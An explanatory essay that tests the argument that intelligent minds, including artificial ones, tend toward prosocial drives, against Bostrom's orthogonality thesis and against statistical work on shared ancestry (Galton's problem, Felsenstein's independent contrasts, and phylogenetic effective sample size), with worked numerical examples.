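# Shared ancestry and the effective sample size of evolved minds

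## The claim that intelligence brings prosocial drives, and the minds it is drawn from

People usually count chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and crows among the most intelligent animals, and all four spend much of their lives in groups and sometimes help one another. Some people infer from this that intelligence tends to bring concern for others in minds of every kind, so a highly intelligent machine would probably have such concern too. Biologists and statisticians worry about such inferences because species descend from common ancestors. Related species resemble one another even in traits that have nothing to do with each other, so ten related species usually provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would. The *effective sample size* of a set of cases is the number of independent cases that would give as much information about a stated quantity as the set does. For evolved minds,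 it may be far smaller than the number of intelligent species.

### The inference in steps

People tend to gesture at the inference more than they write it out. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most intelligent animals known are social, and they often help one another.
2. This pattern reflects a link between intelligence and prosocial drives.
3. The link holds for minds in general, including minds that did not evolve on Earth.
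4. So a very intelligent artificial mind would probably have prosocial drives.

Premise 3, the *coupling claim*, is that greater intelligence tends to come with prosocial drives in minds generally, not only in known animals. Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject it. The conclusion also rests on a usually unstated assumption that the machines people actually build are ordinary members of the population of minds to which the tendency applies.

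Whether intelligence brings prosocial drives depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition is useful here because it leaves open what the ends are. If we count kindness or wisdom as part of intelligence, the claim becomes true by definition and we learn nothing about machines from it.

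*Prosociality* is voluntary behaviour that benefits another individual with little or no loss to the actor. A *drive* is what moves an animal to behave in a certain way. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "basic drives" in advanced AI systems to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom objects that the word suggests a felt urge, of the sort that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing one serves nearly everybody's purposes. In the coupling claim, a prosocial drive is a standing motivation to benefit others for their own sake. It need not involve any feeling, but it must be more than a plan that the agent drops once helping no longer serves its other goals.

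Social skills are also distinct from care for others. A confidence trickster can use his intelligence to work out what people want, what they believe about him and how long their patience will last, without caring about them. So the observation that clever animals are good at living in groups only partly supports premise 1. It shows that they can predict and manage their companions, but not whether they want their companions to do well.

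### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper also contains the *orthogonality thesis*, the standard denial that intelligence and goals have to go together. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals, the goals an agent pursues for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One of Bostrom's imaginary agents counts the grains of sand on Boracay, and another calculates digits of pi for ever. Either could be intelligent, because a search for good plans can serve any goal.

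He allows some exceptions, none of which concerns kindness. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis bears on premise 3, but not on premise 1, or on premise 2 as long as that premise is only about animals. Strictly, it concerns which minds are possible, not how common they are, so a defender of the coupling claim could accept it and still hold that most intelligent minds are kind.

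In a second passage, closer to the problem of the sample, Bostrom writes that human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we judge them against other humans. Under a microscope, their brains would show the same layered cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. Bostrom expects aliens to resemble humans somewhat less than humans resemble each other, though still a good deal. It would not much surprise him if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. One from a social species might also show loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. He argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things even slightly.

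This passage offers an alternative to premise 2. Bostrom attributes an animal's cooperative motives to its evolution as a social creature and treats its intelligence as a separate matter. The coupling claim assumes that intelligence itself helps produce those motives. Both accounts predict clever, sociable, helpful animals, so observing more such animals does little to decide between them. They differ over minds that are clever but never evolved in groups. Bostrom appeals to what evolution could plausibly produce and offers no data. Some of the motives he lists are not gentle, since loyalty to a group often comes with hostility to outsiders.

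The same paper also describes how intelligence could lead to something that looks like a cooperative goal. An agent may miss good bargains if possible partners cannot trust it to keep its side. If it can rewrite its own goals and let the partners check the result, it has a reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal. A more intelligent agent would presumably see this reason sooner. But an agent with this goal can keep every promise it makes without caring how anyone fares. An agent also has less reason to adopt the goal when it does not need partners.

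### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) defends a different kind of link. Its five authors include Thomas Doctor, who works in Buddhist studies, and the biologist Michael Levin. It concludes that "compassion (in the sense of practical concern) and intelligence are tightly linked", which a quick reader could mistake for the coupling claim.

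Doctor and colleagues, however, define *stress* as the gap between an agent's current condition and its optimal one, *care* as concern for relieving stress, and *intelligence* as the degree to which an agent can identify and seek that relief. They compare agents by the "cognitive light cone", the stretch of space and time that an agent's largest goals cover. A bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it. A dog has wider concerns but probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, while humans pursue goals that outlast their own lives.

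The argument then moves from care to intelligence. An agent that takes on the stress of others has more states of the world to measure and change, so its light cone widens, and in this framework a wider light cone means greater intelligence. The limiting case is the bodhisattva, the figure in Mahāyāna Buddhism who vows to attain complete knowledge for the benefit of all sentient beings. Because the vow has no boundary in space or time, the concern of whoever takes it is also unbounded in the formalism.

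Premise 3 needs the opposite direction, from intelligence to care. Doctor and colleagues address this question by imagining an agent that vows only to know everything there is to know. They judge its structure less impressive than the bodhisattva's, because the pursuit of knowledge alone includes no drive to change anything. They do not claim that such an agent would grow kinder as it learned. They do describe a feedback loop in which intelligence and practical compassion increase together, and they hypothesize that the developments leading to superintelligence require care. If that hypothesis were true, the conclusion about artificial minds would follow by a different route, because no uncaring system would become superintelligent.

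The argument is weakest where it moves from Care, as Doctor and colleagues define it, to care for other beings. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose sole goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in all the space and time it can reach. It spends energy on a preferred state of the world on the largest possible scale, so it appears to have an enormous light cone, yet it cares about nobody. Doctor and colleagues discuss some similar cases. They argue that a wish to subjugate everyone for one's own pleasure is narrower than it looks, because personal needs are limited and predictable. They also consider Māra, the "Buddhist devil", who wants to keep every being everywhere from awakening and so looks outward as far as the bodhisattva does. They tentatively answer that Māra only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less measurement and intervention than endless transformation does. This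 is open to doubt, because a demon who meant to stop every awakening in the universe would have to keep watch on every being. The answer also shifts the comparison from how large a goal is to how varied it is, which the light cone does not obviously measure.

Their advice to create only beings with a large, outward-facing capacity for compassion is also hard to reconcile with a strong coupling claim. It would be unnecessary if every intelligent being had that capacity. A Buddhistdoor preview of a conference talk in Taipei also presents the bodhisattva as an ideal to guide the makers of advanced AI, on the condition that care fuels intelligence. The makers would not need this guidance if any advanced AI they built were sure to meet the ideal.

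Doctor and colleagues look for what all intelligent systems have in common, rather than generalizing from a list of clever animals. They want to leave aside the "contingent facts and frozen accidents of the evolutionary journey of life on Earth". That is the right aim for a claim about minds in general, but their main biological example comes from that same journey. Cells that join through gap junctions, small channels between neighbours, share their signals so thoroughly that no cell can distinguish its own signals from another's, and they begin to work for the whole. Such examples can suggest a general principle but cannot show that it holds for minds with no part in that history.

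### A different argument, from reason to morality

A much older argument for a similar conclusion doesn't rely on evidence from animals. Some philosophers hold that any fully rational being would recognize certain moral truths, and that anyone who recognizes them has a motive to act on them, so a good enough reasoner would end up moral.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can answer this with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. On Hume's view, a mind could learn every moral fact and remain unmoved. But Bostrom deliberately avoids depending on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the thesis would still hold if other desires in the agent were strong enough to override them, or if an agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It would also hold if someone could build a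 powerful system so alien that nothing in it functions as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense many philosophers intend. Derek Parfit described a hedonist who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because his argument requires only that the man could be an excellent planner. Similarly, a being could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires.

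The argument from reason does not depend on how many helpful species there are. If reason as such leads to morality, it would do so even in a universe with only one reasoner. The inference from animals is an induction, so it depends on the quality of its sample. Anthropologists had an instructive dispute about sample quality in the nineteenth century.

### Tylor's table and Galton's question

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, a study of marriage and descent, to the Anthropological Institute in London. He wanted to give anthropology some of the rigour of the natural sciences. Over many years he had gathered reports on roughly 350 peoples, and he sorted their customs into tables to find "adhesions", his term for customs that occur together more often than chance would explain.

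Tylor began with the rule that a husband and his wife's relatives, or a wife and her husband's, must not look at or speak to one another. He found some form of it among 66 peoples, more than a sixth of his catalogue. In 45 of them the rule applied only to the husband and his wife's relatives, in 13 only to the wife and her husband's, and in 8 to both. He then turned to the custom of naming a parent after a child, as when the Bechuana in Africa called the missionary Moffat Ra-Mary, father of Mary. More than thirty peoples did this. Fourteen of them also had the rule that a husband avoids his wife's relatives, and Tylor calculated that chance might have produced four. Twenty-two had the custom that a husband lives with his wife's family, where chance might have produced eleven.

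The figure of four can be roughly reproduced. With the mutual cases added to the 45, the husband avoids his in-laws in 53 of the 350 peoples. If the naming custom had nothing to do with avoidance, about the same fraction of the thirty-odd naming peoples would practise it, and 30 × 53 ÷ 350 is between four and five. Fourteen is far more than that. But the calculation treats each people as an independent case, as though no two had got their customs from the same source.

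The statistician Francis Galton was in the audience and questioned this. The institute's journal printed his remarks with the paper in 1889 (Galton, *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*). According to *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018), he argued that customs derived from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. As a made-up example, suppose ten of the fourteen peoples split off from a single ancestral people that already had both customs. The table would then contain five independent conjunctions instead of fourteen. The expected number would also need recounting, because the peoples who lack the customs have relatives too, but the striking excess would be in serious doubt.

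Tylor was aware of this problem and stressed that his customs occurred in widely distant regions, which makes it hard to attribute them all to one local fancy. Such distance can show that a custom arose more than once, but not that it arose sixty-six times. Tylor hoped to trace customs to "causes acting over the whole range of mankind". Generalizing from a table of peoples to all mankind resembles generalizing from a list of clever animals to all minds, though the latter is a larger extrapolation.

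In *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* (1961), Raoul Naroll described the problem as telling "historical" associations between traits from "functional" ones. In a functional association, one trait favours the other, or a common cause keeps producing both. In a historical association, the traits occur together only because they were inherited or borrowed together. Naroll also allowed for mixtures of the two, and there is no reason to think that associations in animals are always purely one or the other.

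### Descent and independence

Shared ancestry can make two unrelated traits seem connected. For example, a survey of ten people might find that six salt their porridge and take their tea without milk, while the other four do neither. If the six are cousins who picked up both habits from their grandmother, they count as one case of the habits occurring together, not six.

The cousins' family tree is a small *phylogeny*, which in biology means the tree of descent that links a set of species, with branch lengths that usually stand for time. Two cases are *independent*, for a given question, if learning the answer for one tells an observer nothing new about the other. The cousins are only partly independent. Anyone who knows one cousin's habits can make a good guess about the rest, but each cousin has had years in which to drop one habit and keep the other. If none of them did, that is some evidence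 that the habits belong together. Because dependence comes in degrees, a group of related cases can count as more than one independent case but fewer than the number of cases in the group.

Researchers still make this mistake. *Parasites and politics* examines the proposal that societies with many infectious diseases develop more cautious or more authoritarian cultures. When Bromham and colleagues reanalysed data on fifty countries, allowing for shared ancestry and geographic distance, the associations of parasites with authoritarianism, democracy, sexual attitudes and language diversity weakened or vanished. *From Text to Thought* gives a similar warning about Italy and Spain, which many studies treat as separate data points although their languages share four-fifths of their vocabulary.

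Bromham and colleagues argue that when the tree is uncertain, including ancestry is more cautious than leaving it out. Leaving it out assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than Zimbabwe, which is a bold assumption and, for most cultural traits, a false one. Similarly, counting chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas as three independent cases makes an implausible assumption about their ancestry. Picking a single representative from each group helps only somewhat. Anthropologists tried this with a standard sample of 186 societies, chosen to be far apart, and around half of its variables still show the effects of shared descent or location. An ape, an elephant and a dolphin make a more varied sample than three apes do, but all three are mammals whose mothers nurse their young.

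Bromham and colleagues distinguish three reasons why correlations across countries can be misleading. Countries can share ancestry, neighbouring countries share an environment, and traits can rise and fall together because of something else. Chocolate consumption, for example, tracks Nobel prizes from country to country, probably because rich countries have more of both. The same problems arise when comparing animals. All known species share ancestry and evolved in one biosphere, and intelligent species may share other features, such as a long childhood, that could encourage both learning and care.

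None of this refutes premise 2. An association that reflects shared ancestry can also be functional, and some associations remain after every correction for ancestry. Supporting the premise requires a count of the separate occasions on which intelligence grew in a lineage, with a record of what happened to prosocial behaviour each time. A list of species does not provide this. Even a good count would support some conclusions better than others. A single intelligent and caring species is enough to prove that such a mind is possible. A claim about mammals could draw on every independent change within the mammals. For a claim about all minds, including those that engineers might build, all life on Earth could amount to something close to one case.

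## How shared ancestry reduces the number of independent cases

### Felsenstein's worst case

In the early 1980s, biologists usually tested whether two traits were correlated across species by plotting one against the other, with one point per species, and fitting a line. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, listed several recent studies of this kind, including regressions of brain weight on body weight in mammals. He argued that they all made the statistical mistake of treating species as independent draws from one distribution, when species on a branching tree are not independent because they share ancestors. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit the article with forcing comparative biologists to consider descent whenever they analysed how traits evolve together.

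Felsenstein started with eight hypothetical species. If all eight split from one ancestor at the same time and then evolved separately, they are eight independent cases. A line fitted to eight points has six degrees of freedom, because estimating the slope and intercept uses up two. Now suppose the ancestor split into only four lineages, and each of them split in two quite recently. The two species in each pair have had little time to diverge, so the plot has roughly four distinct points, each doubled. The line then has about two degrees of freedom, and a researcher who assumes six will too often report a relationship that doesn't exist.

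In the worst case, forty species fall into two groups of twenty that diverged long ago, and the species within each group are fairly close relatives. Two traits evolve at random along this tree, independently of each other. When the traits are plotted, the species form two separate clouds, and an ordinary regression finds a significant slope (P < 0.05), though the traits have no significant relation within either cloud. All the evidence for a slope comes from the gap between the clouds, and a line can always pass through two points. Felsenstein put the number of independent points at "more nearly 3 than 40".

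A plot of twenty primates and twenty rodents could show a link between brain size and food sharing simply because the ancestor of the primates happened to evolve both a larger brain and a habit of sharing food. The twenty primates would then repeat a single coincidence, because they all inherited both traits from that ancestor.

Several obvious remedies fail. A test that uses only the ranking of the species, and so doesn't assume normal distributions, does almost as badly on the forty species (P < 0.065). Picking species at random doesn't help either. Felsenstein imagines two species that each give rise to a hundred nearly identical daughters. A researcher who draws fifty of the two hundred has in effect sampled two species. Some biologists had tried using genera in place of species, but taxonomic ranks do not mark equal amounts of independence. *Drosophila* fruit flies are one genus and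 primates are a whole order, yet biologists think the two groups are equally old.

Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond so quickly to natural selection in the present environment that ancestry does not affect them. He doubted that this happens often, and he wanted anyone who relied on it to say so. Even then, two traits might be correlated only because both respond to the same feature of the environment.

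### A random walk along the branches

Calculating how many independent cases forty related species provide requires a model of how relatives come to differ. Felsenstein used *Brownian motion*, in which a trait takes a tiny step at each moment, up or down with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. After time t, the expected change is zero and the variance of the change is σ²t, where σ² is the trait's rate of evolution. When a lineage splits, both daughter lineages start from the same value and then evolve independently.

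Two species therefore share only the changes in the trait that occurred before their lineages split, and their covariance is σ² multiplied by the length of their shared history. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, collects these lengths in a matrix V. The entry for species i and j is the length of the path from the root of the tree that they share, and each diagonal entry is the full distance from the root to one species. If all the species are alive today, that distance has the same value, T, for all of them. Dividing V by T then gives R, the matrix of correlations between species.

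For example, in a tree whose root lies 100 million years back, two species that split 20 million years ago share 80 of those 100 million years, so their correlation is 0.8. Two species on opposite sides of the root have a correlation of zero. Both still inherited the value at the root, but the correlation covers only changes since then.

A researcher can use a Brownian motion model without ruling out natural selection. Ané notes that some other processes produce the same matrix, including a random walk with a steady trend, jumps at random times, and selection toward an optimum that moves randomly.

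### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein solved this problem by analysing differences between species instead of the species themselves. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. The method requires a tree with known branch lengths.

1. Take two species, i and j, that are neighbours on the tree, and subtract one trait value from the other. This difference is a *contrast*. Its expected value is zero, and its variance is proportional to v_i + v_j, the lengths of the branches that lead to the two species from their common ancestor.
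2. Divide the contrast by the square root of its variance, which puts contrasts from long and short branches on one scale.
3. Remove both species and treat their ancestor as a new tip of the tree. Give it a weighted average of the two values, with weights 1/v_i and 1/v_j, so that the species on the shorter branch counts for more.
4. Lengthen the branch below the ancestor by v_i v_j / (v_i + v_j). The average only estimates what the ancestor was like, and the error in it has the same effect as some extra evolution.

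The researcher repeats these steps until one tip remains. Each round removes one species and produces one contrast, so n species give n − 1 contrasts. LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* shows a tree of six species that yields five contrasts, and notes that several orders of pruning give identical results.

Suppose species A and B diverged one million years ago, and their ancestor diverged from the lineage of C four million years ago. Their values for some trait are 10, 12 and 5, and the trait's variance grows by one unit per million years. The contrast between A and B is 10 − 12 = −2, with a variance of 2, and dividing it by its standard deviation gives −1.41. Their ancestor is assigned the value 11, and the branch leading to it is lengthened from 3 to 3.5. The contrast between this ancestor and C is 11 − 5 = 6, with a variance of 3.5 + 4 = 7.5, and dividing by the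 standard deviation gives 2.19. The researcher repeats these steps for a second trait and checks whether the two sets of contrasts are correlated.

On the tree with two groups of twenty, the procedure gives 39 contrasts, 38 within the groups and one across the ancient split. The gap between the groups, which created the false slope, now counts as one observation in 39, and the procedure scales it down because the branches on either side of the split are long.

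*Phylogenetic regression* has largely replaced contrasts. It fits a line to the original species values but treats their deviations from the line as correlated in the pattern of V. If the deviations follow Brownian motion, it gives the same answer as contrasts. *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) points out that ordinary regression assumes only that the errors are independent, not the data, which is commonly misunderstood. If brain size accounted for all the resemblance between relatives in helpfulness, the errors would be independent and ordinary regression would need no correction, but checking this nearly always takes a phylogenetic analysis.

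The textbook chapter *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* likewise treats the correlation between relatives as a hypothesis to test against the data. A common test is to multiply the shared branch lengths by a number λ between 0 and 1 and find the value that fits best. The tree is unchanged if λ is 1, but if λ is 0 it becomes a star, with every species on its own branch from the root, so the species count as independent.

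### Counting the independent cases

The effective sample size, n_e, is easiest to work out for an average. Suppose that n species each have a trait value with variance s². If they are independent, the variance of their average is s²/n. If every pair has the correlation r, each species partly repeats the others, and the variance of the average is larger:

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of n_e independent species would have a variance of s²/n_e. Setting the two expressions equal gives

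n_e = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size equals the number of species, n, when the correlation between them, r, is 0. When r is 1, it equals 1, however many species there are. For values in between, it cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, ten species are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98, and adding more species can never raise the figure above 2.

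Real relatives are not equally correlated, since some pairs parted much earlier than others. Ané's formula covers any tree:

n_e = 1ᵀR⁻¹1

Here R⁻¹ is the inverse of the correlation matrix R and 1 is a column of ones, so the formula adds up all the entries of R⁻¹. Under Brownian motion, the result is the number of independent species that would give as precise an estimate of the trait's value at the root as the actual species do.

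Take two groups, or *clades*, of three species each. As in the earlier example, the clades parted 100 million years ago and the species within each clade parted 20 million years ago. The matrix R is then

```
        A1    A2    A3    B1    B2    B3
A1     1.0   0.8   0.8   0     0     0
A2     0.8   1.0   0.8   0     0     0
A3     0.8   0.8   1.0   0     0     0
B1     0     0     0     1.0   0.8   0.8
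B2     0     0     0     0.8   1.0   0.8
B3     0     0     0     0.8   0.8   1.0
```

The clades are uncorrelated, so their effective numbers of species can be calculated separately and added. Within a clade the simpler formula applies and gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.15, so the six species together amount to 2.31 independent ones. If each clade had twenty species, as in the worst case, the total would be 2.47. With unlimited species in both clades it would reach only 2.5. A single species from a third lineage that also left the root 100 million years ago would add 1 to the total, over five times what unlimited further species in the two existing clades could add.

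Ané proves that a ceiling of this kind exists on any such tree. Let k be the number of branches that leave the root and t the length of the shortest of them. Imagine that somebody could go back and measure the trait in all k lineages at a time t after the root. Everything that today's species reveal about the root came down through those k lineages, so today's species cannot reveal more than the k measurements would. The measurements are independent and each has a variance of σ²t, so their average has a variance of σ²t/k. One living species, for comparison, has a variance of σ²T. Dividing σ²T by σ²t/k gives the limit:

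n_e ≤ kT/t

For the two clades this is 2 × 100/80 = 2.5, which matches the ceiling above. The limit does not depend on the number of species. It rises only if more branches leave the root or if the branches divide again soon after it. Fossils from near the root would help too, but most ancient lineages have died out, and many left no trace.

Ané applied the formula to two published trees. For estimating the flower diameter of their common ancestor, 25 plant species had an n_e of 5.54, which makes the confidence interval more than twice as wide as it would be with 25 independent species. Forty-nine mammal species had an n_e of 6.11, so treating them as independent would make the interval for their ancestor nearly three times too narrow. In both trees, 15 species chosen for their early branching came close to the maximum n_e, while 15 chosen at random gave a lower one.

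The shape of an evolutionary tree can affect the effective sample size more than the number of species does. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, calculated effective sample sizes for several artificial trees. Fifty species on a lopsided tree, where single lineages branch off one after another, had an effective sample size of 7.8 on average, while sixty-four species on a perfectly symmetrical tree had one of only 2.9. The lopsided tree's value is higher because some of its species evolved separately for most of their history, whereas each species on the symmetrical tree has close relatives that repeat most of its information.

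### The number belongs to a question

The effective sample size of a given set of species depends on what they are used to estimate, and it falls as the group that an average is meant to describe gets wider. The figures so far concern the trait's value at the root. Suppose the question is instead about an ancestor 100 million years older, from which the two clades descend by a single line. Species in different clades then share half their history, and the correlations become 0.9 within a clade and 0.5 between clades. The effective sample size of the same six species drops from 2.31 to 1.40, and adding unlimited further species to the two clades would raise it only to 1.43.

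Another question is whether something unusual happened in one lineage. Three of the 25 plants belong to the Rafflesiaceae, a family of parasites with gigantic flowers. Ané found an effective sample size of 2.72 for estimating the shift in flower size on the branch leading to them, and 3.98 for estimating the ancestral value in the same model. With so little information, only a large shift would show up reliably. Adding species would not help much, because even infinitely many would not make detecting a shift certain. The chance of detection depends mainly on how large the shift is compared with the change a random walk would produce on that branch. A claim that the great apes underwent a special increase in concern for others is a claim about this kind of shift.

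Shared ancestry does less harm to estimates of the slope that links two varying traits. Ané shows that if both traits evolve by Brownian motion on the same tree, the variance of the estimated slope shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it would with independent data, so the estimate converges on the true value as species are added. This is because sister species can be compared without knowing what their parent was like. If the sister with the larger brain is also the more helpful one, that is one observation of how the traits change together, and a pair elsewhere on the tree supplies a separate one. Researchers can learn a great deal from such comparisons even if they don't know the value at which either trait started.

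This is compatible with the conclusion that forty species contain about three independent points. That count describes the raw plot, where the gap between the clouds of points is much larger than the differences within them. The contrasts recover those small differences by magnifying them, but they also magnify measurement error. Sister species that diverged recently probably differ only slightly in how much they help others, so if the scores come from a handful of captive animals, much of the contrast between them may be noise.

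The strength of the inference from animals depends on how it is stated. Adding more apes or dolphins barely strengthens the claim that intelligent animals are, on average, this helpful, because that claim is about a mean. But every additional pair of relatives can help estimate a slope, which describes whether lineages that became more intelligent also became more helpful. Anyone defending premise 2, that the pattern in animals reflects a real link, should therefore look for slopes. Even a perfectly known slope, though, only describes how traits change on this one tree, and the matrix doesn't include minds outside it.

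### Bartoszek's other definitions

Bartoszek calls Ané's quantity the *mean* effective sample size because it measures how much the sample reveals about an expected value. He finds it unsatisfactory for some other purposes. A conservationist may want to know how many effectively distinct species a group contains, and a statistician comparing models of evolution may need a sample size for a formula that penalizes extra parameters. Both need to know how much of the information from each species is not shared with the others, rather than how well the sample estimates an ancestor.

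His *regression* effective sample size measures this directly. For each species, predict its trait value from the values of all the others, and record the share of its variance that the prediction leaves unexplained. If p is the average of these shares, then

n_e = 1 + p(n − 1)

The count starts at 1 because any sample contains at least one species. It stays at 1 if the species are all identical (p = 0) and rises to n if they are independent (p = 1).

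A third definition uses *mutual information*, which measures how much the species' trait values, taken together, differ from what they would be if each species varied independently. The more information the species share, the smaller the count. This definition also works for traits that don't follow a normal distribution. Bartoszek regards his formula as provisional, since he chose one part of it partly because it gave results close to those of the other definitions.

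The table applies the three definitions to the two clades from the earlier example, first with three species in each clade and then with twenty. It also includes Bartoszek's results for the 49 mammals.

| Definition | 6 species in two clades | 40 species in two clades | 49 mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (Ané) | 2.31 | 2.47 | 6.11 |
| Regression | 2.44 | 9.21 | 9.44 |
| Mutual information | 4.11 | 12.41 | 14.13 |

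Apart from the last, the definitions give nearly the same count for six species but very different counts for forty. In this example, at least a fifth of each species' variance is independent of its relatives, so the regression count keeps growing as species are added, while the mean count has almost stopped growing. Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The regression count, which is larger, measures variety within the sample. A higher regression count does not mean a more precise estimate of an ancestor, or of a typical member of a wider group, so it does not show that intelligent animals provide plenty of evidence for those estimates.

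### When evolution is not a random walk

Selection often holds a trait near a value that works well. The usual model is the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a random walk with a pull toward an optimum. The pull gradually erases the effects of old changes, so shared ancestry contributes less to the resemblance between relatives, and all three effective sample sizes go up. For random trees of fifteen species, Bartoszek obtained a mean effective sample size of 3.9 under Brownian motion and 7.5 under the strongest pull he tried. Strong selection could make nearly every species count as an independent case if the species had separated long ago.

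If selection keeps adjusting how helpful animals are, chimpanzees and bonobos could be almost separate cases, which defenders of premise 2 might welcome. But such species give precise evidence about the optimum, and relatives may share an optimum because they share a way of life. Fifteen species that selection has pulled to the same optimum give good evidence of where it is for animals like them, but little evidence about animals or machines for which it would be different. Felsenstein's exception for traits that respond at once to the environment has the same limitation.

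Traits can also evolve in jumps. In *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (Bartoszek, 2018), a trait jumps by a random amount whenever a lineage splits, independently in each daughter lineage. On random trees of two hundred species, larger jumps raised the effective sample size because each jump affects only one daughter lineage. As the jumps grew larger, the regression version of the effective sample size rose quickly, then levelled off well below the number of species.

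A single large jump deep in the tree is a much worse problem because it can make unconnected traits appear related. Uyeda and colleagues started with Felsenstein's worst case, in which two traits evolve separately in two clades, and added an abrupt shift in both traits, by unrelated amounts, somewhere on the branch leading to one clade. The single contrast across the old split became an extreme outlier, far larger than Brownian motion would produce, and pulled the fitted line toward it. The larger the typical shift, the more often the contrasts showed a significant relation between the traits, whether the species within each clade fanned out from a single point or branched in pairs. Phylogenetic regression failed in the same way, and adjusting λ does not fix this, because the analysis goes wrong at both ends of the λ scale.

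These jumps and Bartoszek's have opposite effects because of where they occur. Bartoszek's jumps happen at every split, so they spread independent variation over the whole tree. The worst-case shift happens once, and all descendants of that lineage inherit it. Dramatic one-off changes like this do happen. Uyeda and colleagues mention the evolution of milk in mammals, which has no clear precedent and may have set off a cascade of other changes.

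Uyeda and colleagues propose including the coincidence in the analysis as a rival explanation. In one model, trait Y depends on trait X throughout the tree. In the other, each trait shifted once on the branch between the clades, and the traits are otherwise unrelated. Under the first model, species with more X should also have more Y within each clade. Under the second, the association should disappear once clade is accounted for. For the primates and rodents above, the test is whether brainier primates help more than other primates, and brainier rodents more than other rodents.

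Choosing between models of evolution can be difficult. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* reports that in simulations with a hundred species, 7 per cent of the data sets generated on a tree with λ = 0.5 fitted an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model better, and 16 per cent of those generated by an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process fitted λ better. Most analyses also assume that the tree is correct, and errors in its branching gradually bring back the false positives the method was meant to prevent. An effective sample size depends on both the tree and the model, so a figure such as 6.11 is exact only if both are correct. Comparative psychologists seldom have data on a hundred species, and they often record only whether a species does something. Bartoszek notes that the effective sample size for such a trait cannot exceed the number of separate times the trait changed.

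## Counting separate origins of a trait

Many of the traits that bear on premise 2 are ones that a species either has or lacks, such as making tools or feeding another mother's young. For such traits, the limit that Bartoszek notes is the number of separate times the trait changed. This limit comes from work that the biologists Martins and Hansen published in 1996, and it follows from how inheritance works. Once a lineage has acquired a trait, its descendants have it too unless one of them loses it, so anyone who knows where on the tree the changes happened can work out which living species have the trait without examining them.

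*A final word*, a teaching page on comparative methods, illustrates this with flowering plants. These plants enclose their ovules, the structures that become seeds. They also have double fertilization, in which one sperm cell fertilizes the egg and another helps form the seed's food store. Each feature probably evolved once, on the branch leading to flowering plants. A botanist who sampled hundreds of species with both features and hundreds with neither would still have something like an experiment with one replicate.

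Treating those hundreds of species as hundreds of observations is *pseudoreplication*, or counting several records of one event as separate events. *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models* (2026) gives a made-up example about the order in which lineages acquire features. One lineage has many more species in the sample than the other, and counting them all as independent makes its order look about eight times as likely. When samples are less lopsided, pseudoreplication has little effect on the estimate but still makes the margin of error too small.

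The safer unit to count is the *independent origin*, a separate evolutionary change in which a lineage acquired a trait its ancestor lacked. Losses are also informative. If a lineage became less intelligent, for example, it would be useful to know whether it also became less helpful.

### One coincidence in forty species

Suppose that twenty species use tools and also help unrelated companions, while another twenty do neither. If the traits were unrelated, a table of the four possible combinations would have about ten species in each cell. The actual counts are 20, 0, 0 and 20. Each differs from the expected count by ten and adds 10²/10 = 10 to the chi-square statistic, for a total of 40. The probability of a result this extreme by chance is about 2.5 in ten billion.

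Now suppose that the twenty tool users form a single clade, that both traits arose on the branch leading to it, and that neither trait has changed anywhere since. The only coincidence to explain is then that two traits arose on the same branch.

How unlikely that coincidence is depends on the tree. Suppose the two clades split 100 million years ago, as in the earlier examples, and the twenty species in each clade all split from one another 20 million years ago. The branch leading to each clade is then 80 million years long, and each of the forty species adds a branch of 20 million years, for a total of 960 million. If tool use arose once, at a random place on the tree and for reasons unconnected with helping, the chance that it arose on the same branch as helping is 80/960, or one in twelve, which most people wouldn't find very surprising.

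Adding twenty species to the clade that lacks both traits lowers the chance a little, to one in seventeen, because the new branches are further places where tool use could have arisen and didn't. Additional origins would lower it much more. If the traits had arisen together on two separate branches, each a twelfth of the original tree, the chance would be one in 72. With three such branches, it would be one in 288.

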